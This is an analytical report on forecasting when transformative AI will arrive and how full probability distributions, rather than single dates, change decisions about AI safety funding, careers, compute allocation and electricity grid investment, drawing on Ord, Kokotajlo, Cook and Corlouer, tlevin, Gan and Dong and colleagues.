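In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo to show how much a single year can leave out. Kokotajlo, a member of the AI Futures Project who is known for expecting advanced AI early, forecast when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050, leaving a one-in-five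 chance that the true date lay outside a range of about 25 years.

Ord also divided the forecast by American presidential terms: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for anything later. A newspaper could accurately report this forecast as "2028, most likely" or as "2030, on balance". Ord suspects that almost everyone who heard "four years" would take it to mean about three to five.

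A ministry that faces a loss five times the cost of preparing should act once the probability passes 20%. Kokotajlo's probability of 27% by 2028 is above that threshold. A ministry that looked only at the median of 2030 might see no reason to be ready by 2028.

The public reception of *AI 2027* is the clearest case of people reducing a distribution to a single date. Kokotajlo and colleagues published this detailed scenario of AI progress in 2025. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 some years earlier, but it was later by the time they wrote the scenario, and 2027 was by then an illustrative early case. According to Ord, many media outlets still reported the scenario as a sharp prediction. Ord worried that the public would write off Kokotajlo and his colleagues if 2027 passed without incident.

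Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their scenario's numerical predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that the measured quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they raised to about 75% in July. If the 65% pace continued, the scenario's jump from fully automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of within 2027. Revenue, however, was higher than predicted. The scenario put the leading AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, and Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

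### The forecasts of November 2026

Kokotajlo's estimates have since changed a lot. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months. In August the group changed its dates little and said it felt "somewhat more confident", but in November it changed them drastically.

The cause was mainly METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

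Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They kept only the simulation runs that matched the new estimate. In those runs, the median date for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", an AI that would make a company's human AI researchers unnecessary, was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

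Everyone in the group who worked on the update now thinks such a researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Before the update, the member who expected it soonest had put the chance of its arrival before 2029 at 50%. Those who worked on the update also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

There are two reasons for caution about the filtering step. If fewer than 4% of runs reached the observed speed, a simulation of 1,000 runs leaves fewer than 40, all from the part of the model's distribution that its authors had considered least plausible. The filter also treats an uncertain quantity as known. With AI's share held at 80%, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 would correspond to a speed-up of roughly 1.2 to 2.4, but the February median depends on the single value of 1.7. When Lifland and colleagues also required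 a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the model gave later dates.

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) disputes the 1.7 figure because METR did not rule out that Anthropic had expanded its compute for experiments faster than usual. A company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to do so. Tadepalli also doubts the informal polls in which Anthropic staff reported working up to 12 times faster, because even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade-off, the typical answer was 40% of headcount. Tadepalli calculates that this implies AI speeds up overall progress by a factor of only 1.10 to 1.12, although he expects the true figure to be somewhat higher.

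Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts most of the update but puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 slightly below 50%. The difference between that and "likely" is small for most plans. Tadepalli's objection matters more to a planner because it concerns a measured input that every version of the November forecast uses.

### Predictions that have met an outcome

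Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Many of the forecasts came from a Forecasting Research Institute panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have excellent records on geopolitical questions. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, while experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in 6 months tended to take 6 to 18.

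Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a more favourable picture, based on a separate survey about the end of 2025. The table combines the two sources. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming, OSWorld tests simple computer use, and Cybench tests cybersecurity skills.

| Quantity | Forecast by | Forecast | Outcome |
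|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Survey median | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | Survey median | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | Survey median | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

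Todd made the FrontierMath forecast in August 2025 and was more bullish than most of the panel. AI passed his figure within months, at the time respondents to the other survey had expected. Even on the same benchmark, then, the choice of forecaster made a large difference. In a 2016 survey, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their forecasts "just right" on the whole.

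The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

These comparisons show errors in the medians, but they are weak evidence of whether the intervals were too narrow. Todd reports that three of the five outcomes he forecast fell within his intervals and two did not. If these were 80% intervals, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss at least two out of five about a quarter of the time. The number of misses is less worrying than their size and the fact that both forecasts were too slow. But all five forecasts depended on how fast AI improved, so they were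 not independent, and one surprise about the pace could make several of them wrong at once.

In January 2026, Cotra gave a median of 24 hours for METR's time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be below 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above 40. A bell curve on a logarithmic scale fits these numbers well and puts the chance of exceeding 100 hours at about 1%. By March, she expected the horizon to exceed 100 hours. The forecast has not resolved, and METR may be unable to measure horizons that long, but such a large change in her best guess within two months means that her January distribution was almost certainly too narrow. The AI Futures Model's 4% also suggests too narrow a distribution, if METR's estimate is right.

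### What overconfidence does to a decision

To compare the two kinds of error in the four-year compute example, suppose the forecaster reports half the true standard deviation of total growth, half the true median, or both. The standard deviations below are in log10 units.

| What the forecaster reports | Median | Standard deviation | Stated chance of passing 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true distribution | 398 | 0.4 | 16% |
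| Half the spread | 398 | 0.2 | 2% |
| Half the median | 199 | 0.4 | 4% |
| Half of both | 199 | 0.2 | 0.02% |

If protecting the electricity network costs 1 and an overload costs 10, the planner should act when the chance of an overload is above 10%. The planner would act using the true distribution, but not using one with half the spread, which underestimates the average loss from doing nothing as 0.23 instead of 1.6. A planner who treated the median of 398 as certain would also have failed to act.

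Checking the median would not catch this error, because the median in the second row is exactly right. Making every distribution very wide would not fix the problem either. Doubling the true spread raises the stated chance to 31%, so a planner who should act only above 20% would buy protection that isn't worth the money.

### Correcting forecasts with few outcomes

Weather and electricity forecasters correct such errors by recalibrating. For each past forecast, an analyst divides the error by the standard deviation that the forecaster had stated:

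$$z_i=\frac{y_i-m_i}{s_i}$$

Here *m_i* is the centre of forecast *i*, *s_i* is its stated standard deviation and *y_i* is the outcome, all in log units if the quantity grows by multiplication. If the *z_i* average well above zero, the forecasts are too low and the analyst raises the next one. If the typical size of the *z_i* is 2 instead of 1, the intervals are too narrow and the analyst doubles the next standard deviation.

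The method needs many past outcomes. With five independent errors, the right multiplier for the spread could easily be anywhere from 0.67 to 2.1 times the estimate (a 90% interval for normally distributed errors). With 50, the range would narrow to between 0.86 and 1.2. Todd's five forecasts provide less information than five independent ones would, because they share a common cause.

AI forecasters have made rougher corrections. For example, Lifland and Kokotajlo used their 65% figure to stretch the remaining schedule of their scenario. This moves the date without showing how uncertain the new date is, and the figure rose to 75% within five months. Todd's finding that "six months" from company leaders meant 6 to 18 months is a better model in one respect, because it corrects the central estimate and gives a range.

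Combining several models is another remedy, and it requires no track record. The analyst gives each model's distribution *F_k* a weight *w_k* and adds them up:

$$F(y)=\sum_k w_k\,F_k(y)$$

Suppose two equally credible models of four-year compute growth have medians of 200-fold and 794-fold, each with a standard deviation of 0.2 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. The chance of growth above 1,000-fold is almost zero under the first model and 31% under the second, so it is 15% under an equal mixture of the two. If an analyst instead averages the medians on the logarithmic scale and keeps the same spread, the chance is only 2%. Todd made a similar error. In early 2025 it was unclear whether AI would stay on its faster recent trend or return to the slower one, and his forecasts were often halfway between the two.

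Ord thinks it is reasonable to mix the distributions of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI who forecasts much later dates. This protects against trusting the wrong expert, but not against a surprise that all of them missed. In January 2026, for example, METR's faster trend pointed to a time horizon of about 40 hours at the end of the year, so no mixture of the fast and slow trends would have given much weight to 100 hours. The separate methods behind the November forecasts have a similar weakness, because several start from the same evidence about Anthropic. Mixing models that are each well calibrated also makes the resulting distribution somewhat too wide.

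For forecasts about 2030 and beyond, there are hardly any outcomes to use in choosing the weights. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute collected 169 people's forecasts on catastrophic risks. Even the oldest of these forecasts have had only about four years to come true or fail. Automated forecasters won't soon make up for the missing outcomes. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but researchers still have to find out how far that success extends to other kinds.

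Analysts can learn something earlier from how forecasters revise their probabilities. If *p* is a calibrated forecaster's current probability of an event, the average of all the values it might take next month must also be *p*:

$$\mathrm{E}[p_{\text{next}}]=p_{\text{now}}$$

A forecaster who expects to raise a probability later should raise it now, so a probability of 20% should climb to 60% at most one time in three. Kokotajlo's earlier distribution gave between 10% and 27% to expert-level AI before 2028, and in November his group's range was 35–65%. One jump of that size does not show bad calibration. A long run of revisions in the same direction is more suspicious, and in only five years the Metaculus community went from expecting artificial general intelligence in about 50 years to expecting it in about 5. Kokotajlo's dates moved later between 2023 and early 2026 before they moved earlier,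 which is closer to how a calibrated forecaster's record should look.

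## Simulated decisions about AI safety funding and careers

A funder with a full probability distribution of arrival dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) still has to decide how much to spend this year. Spending now pays for safety research that will be ready if AGI comes early. The funder could instead save the money, earn a return and pay for more research later, unless AGI arrives first. Several modellers have written programs that turn the distribution into a spending plan, and others have made similar calculations for careers. The results depend on the forecast, but often even more on other guesses.

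### From a distribution of dates to a spending plan

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI safety. The funder has stocks of money, research and influence. Research includes technical knowledge and skilled people. Influence is the degree of control over how developers build AGI, through means ranging from personal contacts to legislation.

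Money *M* grows at the interest rate *r* and shrinks with yearly spending on research, *x_R*, and on influence, *x_I*. Research *R* and influence *I* grow with spending and decay over time. With Cook and Corlouer's best guesses filled in, the equations are

$$\dot M = rM - x_R - x_I,\qquad \dot R = x_R^{0.3} - 0.03R,\qquad \dot I = c(t)\,x_I^{0.2}I^{0.3} - 0.25I$$

Because the exponents are small, extra spending has sharply diminishing returns. Doubling the research budget produces new research only 23% faster, because 2^0.3 is about 1.23. Influence has a half-life of about 2.8 years, since the companies that listen to the funder may fall behind their rivals. It also becomes more expensive as others compete for it, so the factor *c*(*t*) falls from 1 in 2015 to 0.6 in 2022 and eventually to 0.02.

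A formula then combines research and influence into a single measure of preparedness, *S*, in which a surplus of one only partly makes up for a lack of the other. If AGI arrives in year *t*, the chance that it goes well is

$$Q(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-l\,(S(t)-S_0)}}$$

This curve is S-shaped, so more preparation helps little when the funder is very unprepared or almost fully prepared, and helps most in between. The constants *l* and *S*₀ represent how hard the problem is. If AGI arrived immediately, the chance of success would be 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case.

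The distribution of arrival dates, *p*(*t*), enters at the last step, which averages the chance of success over all the years in which AGI might arrive:

$$U=\int_0^\infty Q(t)\,p(t)\,e^{-dt}\,dt$$

The discount rate *d* is 2% a year and allows for other catastrophes that would make the work pointless. A program searches for the spending path with the highest *U*. A path that leaves the funder well prepared in 2030 but out of money in 2040 scores well in the early part of the integral and badly in the later part.

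If the funder instead treated AGI in 2040 as certain, only the chance of success in that year would matter. The best plan would then be to spend all the money by 2040 and buy much of the influence shortly beforehand, because influence decays. About 70% of that influence would be gone if AGI came in 2045, and the funder would still have most of it left to buy if AGI came in 2035.

The table gives the average share of capital that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. Two cells contain ranges because Cook and Corlouer give different figures in different places.

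| Difficulty | Median date 2030 | Median date 2040 | Median date 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were actually spending at most 3% a year. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best plans raised *U* by 12–39% when the median was 2030, and by 2–12% when it was 2050.

A harder problem calls for faster spending if the median AGI date is 2030, but slower spending if it is 2040 or 2050. This is probably because of the S-shaped curve. A funder who is far from the steep part of the curve and has decades to reach it does better to let the money grow first. The funder also needs to know whether the problem tends to be harder when AGI arrives early, so separate distributions for date and difficulty would not be enough, as with temperature and wind in the British electricity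 forecasts.

These percentages are not a good guide to a budget for 2027. A median of 2030 was the *short* case in 2022, and the AI Futures Project's November forecasts are even earlier. Cook and Corlouer estimated the starting budget of $4 billion from a pool of wealth, more than half of which belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, and his company FTX collapsed a few weeks after they published. The shape of their distributions is also out of date, because the log-normal curves they used give very little probability to the first few years. They acknowledge, when discussing another version of the model, that any real chance of AGI in those years would raise the best initial rate.

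The arrival date is only one of about 40 inputs, and Cook says he thought about some of them for no more than five minutes. In November 2022 he added a simulation that drew nearly all of them from distributions. In that simulation, the best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year, and the best plan with one change of rate was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. Both are well below the 12% in the middle of the table, so uncertainty about the other inputs may matter as much as uncertainty about the date. The comparison is loose, though, because the simulation used few samples, tested only very simple plans and let the funder spend extra money after a late warning.

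### What better timelines are worth

Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, used the same model to estimate how much a funder gains from a better forecast. He considered two distributions. The "short" one has a median of 2027 and puts half its probability between 2025 and 2030. The "medium" one follows the Metaculus community's forecast at the time, with a median of 2039 and half its probability between 2030 and 2060.

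The funder begins almost certain of one distribution, becomes almost certain of the other, and then changes the spending plan. Judged by the new belief, the utilities of the old and new plans are:

| Change of belief | Old plan | New plan | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| From medium to short | 0.178 | 0.213 | 20% |
| From short to medium | 0.127 | 0.172 | 35% |

Cook's summary gives 40% for the change to short timelines and 20% for the change to medium ones, but the utilities show that these figures are swapped. Cook also says in the discussion that people who are very confident in short timelines have the most to gain. A second version of the model, which covers a community's skills and staff instead of its money, has the same pattern, with gains of 18% and 45%.

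The asymmetry makes sense because a funder who wrongly expects AGI soon spends money that would have grown at up to 20% a year and can't get it back, while one who wrongly expects it late still has most of the money. Completely reversing a mistaken view of timelines is worth about as much as a large donation, since Cook and Corlouer found that a 50% larger starting budget raised utility by 22%, though with somewhat different settings.

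Cook found little or no gain from changing the plan when the funder's credence in short timelines moved by less than 10 percentage points. A forecaster who spends months moving a funder from 50% to 55% has therefore probably not improved the budget. One would expect this near an optimum, where the loss from a slightly wrong plan grows roughly with the square of the error, so a mistake a tenth as large causes about a hundredth of the loss.

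All of these gains come from replacing a wrong distribution with a better one. The funder uses a full distribution in both cases, so the results don't show how much better a distribution is than a point forecast. The right measure would be the value of the stochastic solution, with the median in place of the mean. This is how much better the best plan for the whole distribution does than the best plan for the median date. Cook could calculate this with his model, but he doesn't report it.

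His utilities do limit how much a funder could gain by planning for both distributions instead of one. Suppose a funder thinks the two distributions equally likely but, for simplicity, plans only for the medium one. The expected utility is (0.178 + 0.172) / 2 = 0.175. No single plan can beat the average of the best results under each distribution, (0.213 + 0.172) / 2 = 0.1925, so planning for the mixture can improve on the medium plan by at most 10%. A plan for a single date could do worse than the medium plan, because it also ignores the wide range within each distribution.

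A warning shortly before AGI arrives may be more valuable than a better forecast years ahead. Cook and Corlouer estimated that utility would rise by 36% if the funder had six months' notice and could spend a tenth of the money in that time. This figure is unreliable because research spending has an exponent of 0.3 before the warning and 0.05 after it, so the result depends on whether the program counts money in dollars or millions of dollars.

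### A donor with two possible dates

A much simpler model comes closer to comparing a distribution with a single date. In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Dickens (2026) wanted to know how quickly to give away money earned at a technology company. He assumed that donations would stop mattering after the "singularity", the point at which AI transforms the world, and that he would ideally give the same amount every year until then.

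Dickens should give 20% of the starting sum each year if the singularity is five years away, and 10% if it is ten years away. If both are equally likely, he assigns half of the money to each plan. He then gives 15% a year for the first five years, with 10% coming from the five-year plan and 5% from the ten-year plan. If the singularity hasn't happened by then, he gives 5% a year for another five years.

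A donor with a point forecast might instead plan for the midpoint of 7.5 years and give 13.3% a year. We can compare the plans by assuming that each year's benefit is the square root of the percentage given. This rule is invented, and it favors steady giving over a single large gift.

| Plan | Yearly giving | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Single date, never revised | 13.3% until the money runs out | 22.8 |
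| Single date, revised after five years | 13.3%, then 6.7% | 24.7 |
| Dickens's split | 15%, then 5% | 25.0 |
| Best possible plan for both dates | 16%, then 4% | 25.0 |

Using both dates is worth 9.5% more than sticking to the midpoint. But if the donor gets a new point forecast after five years and spreads the remaining money over the next five, the advantage falls to 1.2%. Dickens recommends recalculating before each donation, because every year without a singularity is evidence about when one will happen.

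A regularly updated point forecast can therefore be almost as good as a distribution when the decision is easy to revise. It is less useful for a commitment such as a ten-year grant or a new institute. Revision also can't help a donor who planned for the earlier date, because all the money is gone after five years. That plan has an expected benefit of 22.4, the lowest of any plan considered here.

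In Dickens's full model, which uses continuous distributions, donations start high and fall rapidly with a Pareto distribution but are more spread out with a log-normal one. The model leaves out investment returns.

The value of money after AGI can affect the best spending rate more than AGI's arrival date does. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, an earlier model by Dickens, also uses a log-normal distribution of arrival dates, but it assumes that any money left after a safe arrival is still valuable. The best spending rate never exceeds 5% a year, even when the median arrival date is only a decade away, and it peaks at 3% when the median is 2050. In an earlier draft, leftover money had no value, and the best plan was to spend far more each decade, sometimes everything.

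All these models leave out other donors, a serious omission for anyone who controls only part of the money. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* argues that philanthropic funding will grow faster than investments in AI, partly because many people with shares in Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to donate but can't yet sell. If a donor's impact depends on their share of total funding, a dollar has more impact now than it will after those people start giving, which is a reason to spend early regardless of the distribution of AGI dates.

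### A degree or a job now

People choosing careers face a similar choice between acting now and building their abilities first. tlevin's *Timelines to what?* (2026) describes someone who could start an entry-level policy job in January 2027 or first spend two years on a master's degree. The degree would make each later year 40% more valuable through the end of 2036, after which it would make no difference.

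If transformative AI arrives at the median date, the end of 2033, starting work now and getting the degree first are equally valuable. Starting now gives seven years of work, while getting the degree first leaves five years, each worth 1.4 years of work without it, which also comes to seven.

A person who takes the degree gives up everything they would have achieved in 2027–28 and achieves 40% more in 2029–36. The degree is the better choice if, without it, their work in 2029–36 would be worth more than 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 times their work in 2027–28.

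When tlevin used a distribution of dates instead of the median, the degree came out barely ahead. The same happens if transformative AI is equally likely to arrive at the end of 2027, 2031, 2033, 2038 or 2050. On average, the person then gets 1.8 years of work in 2027–28 and 4.8 in 2029–36 before it arrives. The job is worth 1.8 + 4.8 = 6.6 and the degree 1.4 × 4.8 = 6.72. Moving the earliest date by one year, to the end of 2028, is enough to put the job ahead, by 6.8 to 6.72.

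Next, tlevin considers when people will make the most important decisions about AI, since some will come years after the technology arrives. The weights come from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt: 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–32, 20% in 2033–36 and 40% later. The degree makes no difference to the last 40%. For the rest, the job scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 and the degree scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63.

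Finally, tlevin accounts for leverage, which is how much difference one person's work can make. If AI arrives soon, fewer people will be working on the problem, and it will be easier to see which companies and officials matter. tlevin therefore multiplies the weight before 2029 by 3 and the weight after 2036 by one third. The four weights become 45, 25, 20 and 13.3, or 44%, 24%, 19% and 13% of their total. With these weights, the job scores 87 and the degree 61.

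| Basis of the comparison | Value of 2027–28 | Value of 2029–36 | Ratio | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median date | 2 years | 5 years | 2.5 | Tie |
| Distribution of dates | 1.8 years | 4.8 years | 2.7 | Degree, narrowly |
| Importance of decisions | 15% | 45% | 3.0 | Degree |
| Importance and leverage | 44% | 44% | 1.0 | Job |

Replacing the median with a distribution changed the outcome by about 2%, while the leverage weights made the degree 30% worse than the job. A much smaller adjustment would have been enough to favor the job, which wins under Greenblatt's importance weights if work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work in 2029–36. The multiplier of 3 comes from an internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and tlevin says it is quite possibly "totally wrong".

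Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) disputes such weights. It estimates that, if humanity avoids an AI takeover, the future would be 30–50% more valuable with full automation of AI research by 2035 than by 2027. A faster transition leaves less time to prevent a small group from seizing power, for example. Someone working against takeover would have to reduce the risk by 30–50% more if automation comes by 2027 to do the same amount of good. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately can probably do this. Funders probably can't, because it takes time to build organisations that can use large sums well. A newcomer choosing a degree falls between the two, so the right multiplier could be above or below 1.2.

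### Ord's case for planning across a broad range

Toby Ord argues in an essay for Forethought that people should plan for both early and late arrival of transformative AI instead of deciding which is correct. His distribution for its arrival has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

Ord warns against two misuses of such a wide range. A minister might pick whichever date is most convenient because experts consider it possible. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that a volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. A government might also wait for the uncertainty to clear up, but by then AI may already be transforming the world, leaving only crude responses.

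Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, and he gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time. The book therefore keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have, so it is still the best choice if it would otherwise be more than 1.25 times as good as the best quick alternative. Ord also discusses the Kokotajlo forecast, which has a median four years away. Under that forecast, a five-year project keeps less than half of its value, so it would otherwise have to be more than twice as good as the quick alternative.

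Point forecasts make these discounts all or nothing, so someone who plans for 2038 counts the book at full value and someone who plans for 2030 counts it as worthless. This error changes the decision only if the alternative is about as good. Ord suspects that people's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that a project needing five to ten years would remain the best choice about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. He also accepts that direct work on AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, which can outweigh the risk of finishing too late.

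The case for spreading effort is stronger for a whole community than for one person, because a field of thousands can divide its people among periods, while a writer can't usefully write a fifth of a book. If every doubling of effort aimed at a given period adds the same benefit, and work aimed at one period is useless in the others, the best division of effort is proportional to the probability of AI arriving in each period. Under Kokotajlo's distribution, 28% of the effort would go to AI arriving in the current presidential term. Tripling the weight of that term, in line with tlevin's multiplier, would raise its share to 54%.

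Ord thinks governments and academics prepare too little for early arrival, while people already working on AI safety may neglect projects that need more than five years. He would like more new research fields, organisations and training programmes. He also advises against tying plans too closely to today's leaders and companies. By 2035, for instance, American export controls may have pushed China into building its own chip industry.

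One reply to Forethought's essay accepts the broad distribution but still recommends that most people focus on short timelines. It gives a 25% chance of full automation of AI research within two and a half years, and argues that work aimed at early arrival is usually still useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival is less often useful if AI comes early. This challenges the assumption that work for one period is useless in another. If the reply is right, a community loses little by aiming early, and the exact distribution matters less.

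### When the length of the transition hardly matters

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a decision that can be made without a distribution of dates. An AI company divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, and a regulator wants more of it to go to safety. Gan asks whether that compute should come from customers or from capability research.

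The model follows one path, with 18 months between an AI that automates coding and one that surpasses top experts. At full speed, 50% of the compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project.

Taking compute from customers reduces their service immediately, while slowing capability research makes them wait longer for better models and for the compute that research will release when it finishes. Which option harms customers less depends on the share of total compute they can use after the 18 months. If that share is more than 63.5%, the compute should come from customers, because they benefit a lot from research finishing early. If it is less, some should come from capability research too.

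Gan repeated the calculation for other transition lengths and found a threshold of 60.6% for 9 months and 60.9% for 36 months. With a longer transition, each cut to research causes more months of delay, but customers who give up compute also go without it for longer, and the two effects nearly cancel. In Gan's two main cases, customers can use either 45% or 95% of the compute afterwards. The threshold lies between those figures for all three lengths, so a regulator with a single forecast of 18 months would make the same choice as one with a distribution from 9 to 36 months.

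The result applies only to who should give up the compute. Gan refitted the model to the same 75% risk for each transition length, so the calculation doesn't show whether a longer transition is safer.

Uncertainty about the share of compute that companies devote to research matters far more. If the share is above 64%, capability research should always contribute. If it is below 42%, customers alone should pay, even if their own share of compute could not grow afterwards. OpenAI's estimated research share fell from about three quarters of compute spending in 2024 to about half in 2025. Anthropic's accounts imply a share of at least 73% for the first half of 2026, although that figure includes free users and the company's internal use. A regulator therefore has good reason to want a distribution for the research share.

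The regulator also has to decide when to use the extra safety compute. If that compute is taken from serving customers, the best plan with a constant safety share cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. A plan that starts with more than a third of all compute on safety and lowers that share as AI improves cuts the risk to 51.0% with the same loss of service. The share changes when AI reaches set levels of capability, so the company can follow this plan without forecasting dates.

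Gan also tested plans that the regulator must commit to before knowing how safety research works. In the worst case, the best such plan left the risk of catastrophe 5.9 percentage points higher than if the regulator had known before choosing. Learning in advance whether safety research also speeds up capability would eliminate that gap, but learning whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it.

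## Investment in electricity supply and computing capacity

Electricity companies have to order power lines and generators before they know how many AI data centres will need them. Xie, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems*, estimate that a large data centre can appear within 12 to 24 months, while new generation and transmission usually take three to seven years. They add that planners have made little use of stochastic optimisation for uncertain demand. A few researchers have now applied it to AI data centres. Their models, which simulate planners' decisions rather than record real ones, offer the most direct comparison yet between planning with a distribution and planning for one assumed future.

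### Seven data centres that may never arrive

*Transmission Expansion with Large, Discrete Data Center Realization Uncertainty* (Dong, Talkington and Xie, 2026) uses a simplified 21-region model of the grid in the Mid-Atlantic United States. In seven of the regions, a developer has proposed a data centre that would draw 3,000 megawatts, about the output of three large nuclear reactors. Each project is either built at full size or not built, which gives 2^7 = 128 possible futures.

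The planner decides how much capacity *u* to add to existing lines before learning which projects will go ahead. The new capacity costs *C*(*u*) a year. If the lines can't carry enough power in future *s*, some demand goes unserved, at a cost of $10,000 per megawatt-hour, and *Q_s*(*u*) is the yearly cost of that shortage. A stochastic planner weights each future by its probability *π_s* and solves

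$$\min_u\; C(u)+\sum_s \pi_s\,Q_s(u)$$

The other planners use the same grid and costs but replace the sum with something simpler. One assumes all seven projects will arrive. Another sets a cut-off, treats every project at or above it as certain and leaves out the rest, much as utilities do when they screen requests. A robust planner ignores the probabilities and uses the highest shortage cost in any of the 128 futures. On this grid, the robust plan was the same as the plan for all seven projects.

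In the main example, five projects each have an 80% chance of arriving, and the projects in regions 1 and 10 each have a 10% chance. The last four columns show unserved energy in megawatt-hours a year.

| Plan | Yearly cost of new lines | Only the five likely projects arrive | The five and region 10 | The five and region 1 | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build for all seven | $43.6 million | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
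| Build for the five likely ones | $3.3 million | 0 | 8,991 | 121,198 | 132,570 |
| Stochastic | $18.5 million | 0 | 2,685 | 5,555 | 12,956 |

If the five likely projects arrive and each of the other two has a 10% chance of arriving, the expected yearly cost, including shortages, is $27 million for the stochastic plan, $44 million for the plan that covers all seven, and $134 million for the plan that covers only the likely five.

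Dong and colleagues repeated the exercise with 397 sets of probabilities, in which each project had a 10%, 30%, 50% or 80% chance of arriving. The next table gives yearly averages when the planner's probabilities are correct. "Later corrections" are the cheapest extra lines that would end all shortages once the planner knows which projects have arrived. The total cost includes the original lines and the shortages but not the corrections.

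| Plan | New lines ($ million) | Unserved energy (MWh) | Later corrections ($ million) | Total cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | 26.4 | 474 | 1.4 | 31.1 |
| All seven, or robust | 43.6 | 0 | 0 | 43.6 |
| Cut-off at 30% | 28.3 | 4,442 | 0.9 | 72.7 |
| Cut-off at 50% | 16.5 | 20,317 | 3.7 | 219.7 |
| Cut-off at 80% | 7.6 | 49,158 | 7.9 | 499.1 |

Dong and colleagues point out that the stochastic plan was bound to have the lowest total cost because it minimises that quantity. The model's contribution is to estimate the size of the saving, which is 29% compared with building for everything. Some of the saving comes from putting lines in better places. The planner with a 30% cut-off spends slightly more on lines than the stochastic planner but leaves nine times as much energy unserved.

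The cut-off plans perform badly mainly because their cut-offs are much too high for these costs. In the example above, leaving out the two unlikely projects saves $40 million a year, but if the one in region 1 then arrives alongside the other five, the shortage costs $1.2 billion a year. By the cost-loss rule, the planner should prepare for that project if its chance is above roughly 3%, and a cut-off near 3% would include every project in the study. The plan for all seven is therefore the fairer comparison, and the 29% figure is a better guide to the value of the probabilities than the very large gap between the stochastic plan and the cut-off plans.

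Dong and colleagues left out another obvious alternative, in which a planner counts each project at its expected size. A 3,000-megawatt project with a 50% chance of going ahead would then count as 1,500 megawatts of certain demand. The value of the stochastic solution is usually measured against this baseline.

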